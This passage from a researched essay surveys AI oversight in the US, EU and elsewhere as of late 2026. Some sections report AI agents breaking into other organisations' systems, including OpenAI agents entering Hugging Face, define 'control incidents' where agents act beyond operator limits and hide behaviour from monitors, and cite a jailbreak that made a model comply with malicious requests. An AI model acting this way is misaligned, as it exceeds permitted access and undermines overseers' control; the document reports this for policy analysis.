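# Government oversight of advanced AI, and how well institutions have managed dangerous technologies

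## The belief that capable people are managing the risks, and how to test it

Frontier AI is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and for the companies that develop them. A general-purpose model learns from very large amounts of text, code and images, and can then do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, looking for flaws in software or, as an "agent", carrying out a long task on a computer with little supervision. Only a few companies build frontier models. The best known are American (OpenAI with ChatGPT, Google with Gemini, Anthropic with Claude, Meta, and xAI with Grok), and China also has developers, such as DeepSeek. Many people already use their models. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and 49% said they used chatbots.

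Most software reaches the market without government review. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) lists reasons to treat frontier models differently. Their developers intend them to match people at any mental task that can be done on a computer, including fraud and cyberattacks. Software is easy to copy, so one harmful use can become a million. Ball expects an ability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year, which would make it available to many more people. Researchers also do not fully understand how the models work or how to control them.

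There is an economic reason too. The buyer of a faulty toaster is usually the person it burns, so customers push manufacturers towards safety. But the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) points out in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who neither build it nor buy it. For example, a runaway model could attack a company that was never its developer's customer.

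Many people assume that someone competent is managing the risks of AI. It is hard to say how many, because pollsters have asked instead whether people trust governments and companies to handle AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten lacked confidence in US companies to develop it responsibly. People elsewhere tend to be more trusting. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55% across 25 countries trust their own country to regulate AI, and IT-Online reports that the figures in the same survey range from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports median trust of 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States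 and 27% for China. But a person who distrusts Congress may still assume that experts at some government agency are monitoring the labs. That assumption is about what is happening now, so it can be checked against evidence.

### Four grades of power

Oversight here means a public body's power to learn what a developer is doing, test it, set conditions on it, or stop it. Restaurant inspectors have all four powers. They can demand the fridge's temperature log, check the chicken with a thermometer, make buying a new fridge a condition of staying open, and close the restaurant the same day.

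For a frontier developer, the counterparts would be a duty to report a safety failure, an official examination of a model before release, a rule that the model must carry certain safeguards, and an order to halt training or withdraw a product. In political debate, "oversight" can mean any of these. The measures Ball thinks a frontier regime should encourage include informing the public about risks and giving the government models to test for national security threats. Both are useful, but neither gives officials the power to stop a developer from training or releasing a model.

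Two complications arise at every grade. First, a company may be cooperating by choice rather than because the law requires it, and it can stop when it has something to hide. Second, a government's powers can stop being effective. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who has them can run a copy and remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power, as Ball notes. Ordering the company to stop would not affect those copies.

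### Three views of who is in charge

Governments themselves mostly hold that existing institutions are adapting, as they adapted to earlier technologies. The White House, in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to rely on existing regulators with knowledge of their own sectors and on standards led by industry. British ministers reason the same way. "AI is already regulated in the UK", the minister Kanishka Narayan wrote in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and most systems should face regulation at the point of use. A medical regulator knows medicine, on this account, and will judge a diagnostic program better than a general AI office could. (The essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes a fuller academic case for continuity.)

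The belief has some basis. In January 2026 the British government wrote to 19 regulators asking each for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI, according to the House of Lords debate in Parallel Parliament (2026). The letter to the Civil Aviation Authority set a deadline of May and raised the problem of how to approve a product that keeps changing after approval.

Oversight is weakest before AI systems are put to use. When a committee of the UK Parliament asked Narayan how the country manages risk during design and development, he replied that it helps to talk about specific risks, and that existing laws, such as those on privacy, also bind developers. Oli Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, accepts that regulation at the point of use works well for some issues but wants rules for the most powerful models themselves. The American plan, as it stood in March 2026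 before the incidents of the summer, left a similar gap. The White House also asked Congress to bar the states from regulating AI development, so neither a state nor a new federal regulator would set rules for how firms build their models. On development, the plan asked only that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models and consult their developers.

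A second group thinks that nobody adequate is in charge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI at OpenAI, published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. In its last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he wrote that his scariest realisation was that "there is no crack team coming to handle this". Children, he wrote, imagine that heroic scientists, extremely capable military men and calm leaders will step in. He found perhaps a few hundred people who understood what was coming, and called them great and honourable, "but they are just people". He still wanted the state involved. He considered superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) a matter of national security and wanted its core infrastructure under American control.

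This testimony deserves some weight because it comes from someone who knew the field from inside. It is also an impression that rests on a forecast, and no count or method supports the figure of a few hundred. Kannegieter (2024) objected that the essay's case that human-level AI is imminent depends on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner also has a stake in the thesis. Fortune (2025) profiled him as the head of a $1.5 billion hedge fund.

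People who hold this comfortable belief usually infer it from the stakes, which are so large that surely someone is dealing with them. Aschenbrenner's remark lacks a theory of when that inference works, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, offers one in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He compares the inference to an old joke about an economist who will not pick up a $20 bill because, if it were real, someone would have taken it already. The economist's reasoning is right in some places. Yudkowsky would not bet against the short-term prices of large companies' shares, because thousands of people look for errors in them, each earns money by correcting one, feedback comes quickly, and nobody can veto a correction.

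His contrasting case was the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars. One committee controlled the money supply, its members earned no bonus if the economy grew, and an outsider who saw the mistake could neither fix it nor profit from it. Under that arrangement, even very high stakes don't guarantee a right answer. He concluded that finding the bank's governors incompetent would not be very surprising, though finding them competent would be no surprise at all.

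He adds that the bank soon changed course under a new governor and that real growth then reached 2.3%. A reader replied in a comment on the chapter that output per working-age adult had grown by 1.4% a year from 1992 to 2007, not far below the American 2.0%, and that unemployment had never passed 5.6%. One growth figure after one change of policy cannot settle that dispute, and Yudkowsky himself calls the example cherry-picked. His argument about incentives doesn't depend on it. That argument gives reason not to assume competence in certain places, but doesn't show whether competence exists there. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he warns that careless people will detect inadequacy every time they look for it. Anyone testing the belief therefore has to name in advance the observations that would count in its favour.

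The remaining view is that firms, insurers and courts should oversee AI instead of government. Its supporters say that officials understand the models less well than the labs do and that fixed rules become outdated. Ball's example is that several legal thresholds for a "frontier" model predate the technique of training a finished model further to reason step by step, and would have missed models that were plainly at the frontier. He proposes that government-licensed private bodies certify developers that volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Others would rely more on lawsuits. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) present liability as a cheap way to reduce risk when much is uncertain. Liability is attractive because a firm that must pay for harm has reason to look for precautions that no official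 has thought of.

Weil agrees about the problem but objects to part of the proposed solution. He argues that a developer that picks and pays its own certifier will find a lenient one, much as issuers of securities shopped among rating agencies before the 2008 crash. He would require developers to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges the danger loses its own money. His proposal has precedent. In 1894, when electricity was new and fire insurers were paying for the buildings that burned, they backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. American fire codes still come largely from private bodies, including one that fire underwriters founded in 1896, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

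As that title suggests, insurers may not want the job. According to an article in Lawfare, officials and companies once expected cyber insurance to improve security better than government could, since insurers had the claims data and rewrote their policies every year. The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI risks in a way that makes firms safer. A post from the Institute for Law & AI responding to them is more hopeful, but concedes that many conditions would have to be met.

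The size of the possible losses is the harder problem. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil concedes that no private pool of capital could cover a loss that large. An insurer has no more at stake in losses beyond its capital than a paid auditor does. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests covering some of the gap with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a defined disaster happens. Weil still wants targeted public oversight of the extreme risks that premiums do not reflect, so managing the worst cases would still depend on whether a public body is competent.

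### Five conditions

The belief that capable people are managing the risks is too vague to test as it stands. For it to be true, someone must be responsible for the risks, be able to see the danger, have the skill to judge it, be independent of those they oversee, and be able to act in time.

| Condition | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is responsible | The law names a body that must answer for frontier risks, and it takes charge when something goes wrong | Agencies point to one another, or only the developer has a duty |
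| They can see the danger | Officials learn of a dangerous ability from their own tests or from compulsory reports | Officials learn of it from the press, or when a company chooses to tell them |
| They have the skill to judge it | Official testers find faults that the developer missed | Posts stay empty, or officials need the developer to interpret the results |
| They are independent | The body issues an unwelcome finding and keeps its budget and staff | The developer picks or pays the examiner, or findings soften after complaints |
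| They can act in time | A release waits or changes because of what officials found | The decision comes after the model is in wide use |

All five conditions have to hold for the same danger at the same time. An excellent testing team does little good if its report goes to someone with no power to delay a release. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. The people who understand frontier models best tend to work, or to have worked, for the companies that make them, so a body that hires for skill may lose some independence, while one that hires only outsiders may not understand what it is examining. The same conditions apply to an insurer or a private certifier.

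Outcomes are a poor way to judge how well officials manage risks, because a year without accidents may be luck and a serious accident can happen under a good regulator. The right-hand columns of the table therefore cover what officials do.

### What the evidence can show

Six kinds of evidence bear on the conditions, and each has a blind side:

- Laws and budgets show what a body may do and how many people it can pay, but not whether it uses its powers well.
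- The AI incidents of 2026 show how officials and companies behaved when real systems went wrong, though the cases are few and much of the detail comes from the developers.
- Official inquiries into major accidents can establish who knew what, and when, but not how often the same failings pass without harm.
- Safety statistics and records of near misses can show that an industry became safer; they rarely show on their own that its regulator was the cause.
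- Experiments on inspectors and auditors can isolate a cause, such as who pays the auditor, in a setting that may be a long way from an AI lab.
- Studies of officials and experts measure how well such people judge and forecast on average, which leaves open what a particular minister will do in a crisis.

Inquiries need particular care, because governments set them up after something has gone wrong. In a made-up example, managers at 40 of 100 chemical plants ignore warnings, and two of those 40 plants explode. Investigators visit the two and correctly find ignored warnings at both. But a reader who sees only their reports would think ignored warnings nearly always lead to disaster, even though the other 38 plants did not explode. The reader would also learn nothing about an inspector who prevented a third explosion, because there would be no inquiry into that plant.

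Statistics include the plants that have had no accidents, but they need many trials. If each trial carries the same independent chance *p* of disaster, the chance of *n* trials in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual standard, the highest risk still plausible after a clean record is the *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. A million flights without a crash would limit the risk to about three in a million per flight, but ten model releases without a catastrophe would limit it only to about 26% per release. Even that limit is too favorable, because it treats all ten releases as alike, while developers, as Ball observes, alter their models almost weekly.

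Near misses, events that could have become accidents but did not, can provide some of the missing evidence about how well risks are managed because they are much more common than accidents. But they are useful only if people report them, and a rise in reports may mean that danger has increased or that people are reporting more honestly.

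## Laws, budgets and testing in the United States

As of December 2026, no federal law requires an AI developer to let officials examine a frontier model before release. The federal government relies on an executive order under which companies may submit their models for testing, a small testing center in the Commerce Department, and a pact that six companies signed in September. The binding rules come from a few states, and Congress is debating whether to override them.

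### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed this executive order, which is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, on June 2, 2026. It deals mainly with cybersecurity, because AI models have become good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. The order allows up to 30 days for reviewing new models. The White House had earlier considered 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow down innovation.

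The process, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, works like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the electronic intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps defend civilian networks) had 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold.
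2. The NSA's director decides whether a model passes the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

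The 30 days end with the model's release to partners, so officials may see it well before the public does. But under section 3(c), none of this can be read as authorizing a mandatory license or preclearance. If NSA testers found on day 29 that a model could shut down a regional power grid, they could warn the developer and urge it to wait, but the order gives them no power to delay the release. They would need to rely on another law, as the administration did in June when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to a model.

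The order is also narrow. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* points out that it does not deal with AI governance outside cybersecurity. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not meet the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the danger. The order also provided no new money, so agencies must pay for the work from existing budgets. The Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse it was supposed to set up to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

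Putting the NSA in charge has advantages, because few public bodies know as much about breaking into computers and AI developers do not pay for its work. But it also puts an intelligence agency in the lead instead of a civilian standards body, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes. Developers may not know in advance whether a model will count as covered, and outsiders cannot comment on the criteria, though they usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

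The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work and do not depend on developers for money. Adding these assessors would take more time and money, though the centers already have the secure facilities and staff.

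Ropes & Gray expect that once most competitors join a voluntary arrangement, a company that stays out will face informal pressure to take part. This may already be happening. Officials get to examine some of the most capable models before the public can use them. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. According to CBS News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the review "productive".

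### The unpublished framework

The order left the terms of these reviews to a "voluntary framework". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official said the framework was complete by the August 1 deadline and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies at a White House meeting on August 4 agreed to the framework, but the administration did not plan to publish it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News. Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place.

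That had not changed by early November. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes for the group that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without any law authorizing it to do so. The order's text doesn't support the claim that the executive branch is choosing, because it gives officials no veto. But if a company feels unable to refuse, the public cannot find out how much control officials really have.

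The government's first release of records on its AI testing framework ran to 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On October 30 the government refused to hand over the key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small site called Bot Mutiny, gives the most detailed account. It describes the government's letter and its index of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government cited only one record on the framework's legal basis, a draft executive order from May.

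The other 28 records are messages to AI labs naming the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated June 25. If the index is accurate, officials were clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

The government mainly argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security. Semafor's *View* is more charitable than most critics and suggests that there may not be much to hide yet. It reasons that nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the reviews are mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new cyber abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

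This is a fair reason to keep the test secret. If the NSA published it, developers could train models to do well or badly on it, and foreign governments would learn which attacks worry the agency. The argument is weaker for withholding everything else, because the government could disclose how many models it has reviewed, and how often a developer changed something as a result, without revealing how to attack anything.

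According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), sources said in September that it was still unclear how a developer should approach the government, who reviews the models and how to define a covered model. The framework also had no public standard for reporting incidents. The White House replied that it was still working with industry to put the framework into practice.

### CAISSI

The Biden administration created the government's civilian testing center as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change follows an order Trump signed on September 29 that directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Mascellino (2026)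 reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the center access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for publishing the test results and did not include every frontier company. The center still published some results. Late in 2024 it and its British counterpart reported on joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

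That is good evidence of skill, since official testers measured a danger themselves and published a number that others could check. It is weaker evidence of independence, because an American agency can easily publish a finding that embarrasses a Chinese competitor. Publishing a similar finding about an American company would have been a harder test.

Since then the center has become less visible. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November 8, puts the center's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been serving as acting director.

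The center has also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. It had stopped by August, when members of Congress began asking why, though the exact date is unclear. The Associated Press reports no official reason, and the White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the center.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, and the AP's report does not identify the office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money, which would help a team with $10 million and no permanent director. OpenAI has urged policymakers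 to give the center more money and support.

Both readings may be right. The White House could raise the center's budget and also take an interest in how the center words a report on a politically important company. When the center was publishing its evaluations, outside researchers could compare them with their own tests and might have noticed if the findings became milder. They can't do that without the reports, so the arrangement is riskier now than it would have been in 2025.

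### The White House accord

After a summer in which several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, and the other five are Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino describes the two-page text, the companies should have four layers of control:

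- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

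Banks use a similar arrangement, and it has merits. An engineer who finds a problem has someone to tell besides the manager who wants to ship the product, and a director who has read an auditor's warning cannot later claim ignorance. But none of the four layers gives the auditor's report to a public body. The company also hires the auditor, which Weil warns against.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to apply to the rest of the industry. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

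Administration officials met the companies again on December 3, and the accord gained some deadlines. According to a White House statement summarized by CNA (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards should follow by January 31, 2027. By then, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

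These dates make the accord easier to check. By early January anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. It will take longer to learn how much access the auditors have, whether they can publish what they find, and what happens to a company that misses a date. CNA's summary of the White House statement mentions no penalty.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate the government's work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and two other senior officials. The force answers directly to the president and his chief of staff.

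This could help with responsibility, the first of the five conditions. Treasury, the NSA, CISA, NIST and the White House cyber office all have some part in overseeing AI, and a body with direct access to the president could settle disputes among them. But Trump gave the Force the task of keeping America the world leader in AI, which will conflict with managing the technology's risks whenever the safer choice is to delay an American model. Trump has also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times.

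The Force's first meeting, in late October, was about how existing laws could apply to AI. Baker Botts describe the Force's task as considering whether liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. At the meeting on December 3, members repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. Trump has also asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI risks, according to the Associated Press.

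Ferguson's own agency, the FTC, may matter more. It enforces consumer-protection law and has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. That would give officials information that companies had not chosen to share, which none of the voluntary arrangements can guarantee. But the investigation responds to past events, and consumer law was not written to decide whether a model is safe to train. Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors.

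### The October incident practices

On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. CAISSI helped write them, so it is still doing some public work. The National Law Review calls the document the first government effort to tell designers and deployers how to reduce the risks of AI agents.

It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise limits set by its operator. A near miss counts if the risk of such an incident was foreseeable or imminent. A control incident differs from an ordinary cyberattack because the AI system is the source of the trouble, not its victim. If a company asks an agent to test the company's network and the agent also breaks into a supplier's network, that is a control incident. But if the agent did so because a hacker had hidden instructions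 on a web page it was reading, the agencies would count the action as instructed and the case as an ordinary cyberattack.

The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Companies should give an agent only the access it needs, keep it away from the logs and monitoring systems that record what it does, and expect it to find and exploit mistakes in its setup. After an incident, they should save the model's weights and the record of its actions, shut down the affected agents, and pause similar ones. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The practices also include advice on retraining a model after an incident without teaching it to hide the same behavior better.

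This detailed, practical advice is evidence that some people in government understand how agents go wrong, but companies can ignore it. Existing laws require some reports of cyber incidents, and the document also calls for companies to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA. The National Law Review expects the practices to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and court cases, because a judge could use them as a benchmark when deciding whether a developer acted reasonably. If courts use them this way, their main effect would come after someone had been harmed.

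### State laws

California was the first state to set binding safety rules for frontier developers. Its law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise safety concerns, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

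Under SB 53, California can learn some things and set a few conditions, but it doesn't test models and can't hold one back. The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a group of agents broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, the break-in could fall outside both parts of the definition. Something similar happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Axios reported that state laws did not cover that break-in.

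New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the state could not enforce the law's main duties during the incidents of 2026. The act resembles the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

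California legislators have also considered who should check AI developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 provided for the attorney general to designate private bodies to certify developers, much as Ball proposes. AB 1405, introduced the same year, provided for a state register of AI auditors, which would at least let the public see who they are.

Other states show how much political pressure these laws attract. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. Then the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state's Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, went on to unseat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.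 (Utah voters had many reasons to choose between the two men, so this is not a referendum on AI safety.)

### Congress after the midterm elections

The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. A budget bill in Congress included a ten-year ban on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of the executive measures is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor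 the FTC has the authority to override state laws without Congress.

Congress does have that authority. A bipartisan House draft in June would have let federal law override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It covers developers that train models above the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law. In its original form, it would also stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main things California and New York regulate.

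The November elections changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate and will control both chambers from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

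Companies want one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued at a panel on December 1 that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small firms and could drive some services out of a state. His group estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster adoption of AI, based on its own assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia, who was on the same panel, responded to the idea of a three-year freeze by saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. That division makes sense, but it works only if Congress passes a law on catastrophic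 risks.

Even with a Democratic majority, a new law will need votes from some Republican senators and either Trump's consent or many more Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Both parties have shown some interest. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has Democratic and Republican leaders and plans to help write bills and assess the causes of AI malfunctions. Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas without the president's approval, so from January the new majority can demand documents and testimony from AI companies, and perhaps an explanation of why CAISSI stopped publishing.

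### Powers and resources in December 2026

| Body or measure | Grade of power | Voluntary or binding | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partner agencies, under Executive Order 14409 | Test a model's cyber abilities if the developer grants access | Voluntary | No new money in the order |
| CAISSI | Test models by agreement; write guidance | Voluntary | $10 million a year; an acting director |
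| White House accord | No direct government power; companies monitor themselves and hire auditors | Voluntary | Companies hire the teams and auditors |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate agencies; consider how existing laws apply | No new power over developers | Four named leaders, all with other government posts |
| October incident practices | Receive reports of control incidents and near misses | Voluntary, apart from reports that other laws require | CAISSI and the NSA receive the reports |
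| FTC | Demand documents and testimony; act against unfair or deceptive practices | Binding | Works through its existing staff |
| California, SB 53 | Require published plans and incident reports; seek fines | Binding since January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | Require published plans and incident reports; seek fines | Binding from January 1, 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

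## Laws, budgets and testing in Europe, Britain, China and elsewhere

The European Union has powers over frontier developers that no US federal agency has. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand a developer's documents, examine its models and have a model taken off the European market. Britain has a well-funded testing institute with no legal power over developers. China reviews chatbots before companies offer them to the public, but mostly to control what the chatbots say.

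### Which models the AI Act covers

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Much of the law regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The EU has postponed the main duties for these "high-risk" uses to December 2027 and August 2028, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The delay does not apply to the law's separate rules for general-purpose models.

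These rules sort models mainly by how many arithmetic operations their training took. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

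The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do large-scale harm across the EU. That threshold is a tenth of California's. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the computation suggests, and the Commission decides.

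The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power if its abilities or impact match those of the leading models, and it can change the threshold, under the European Commission's *Article 51*. These powers partly address Ball's complaint that fixed thresholds miss new training techniques, although the Commission still has to notice such models.

Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties:

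- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, whether they come from the model's development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the buildings and machines that hold it against theft and misuse.

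A developer that offers its model in the EU has these duties even if it publishes the model's weights or is based outside the EU. But providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also does not cover military uses, as the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, acknowledged in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

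The law is less clear about models that a company is still testing. Most duties depend on whether the company has placed the model on the EU market. The Commission interprets this to include some internal use, for example when a company relies on the model to provide a service to others. A model that only its developer's test team can access is a harder case, and several of the summer's incidents happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide.

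### What the code of practice adds

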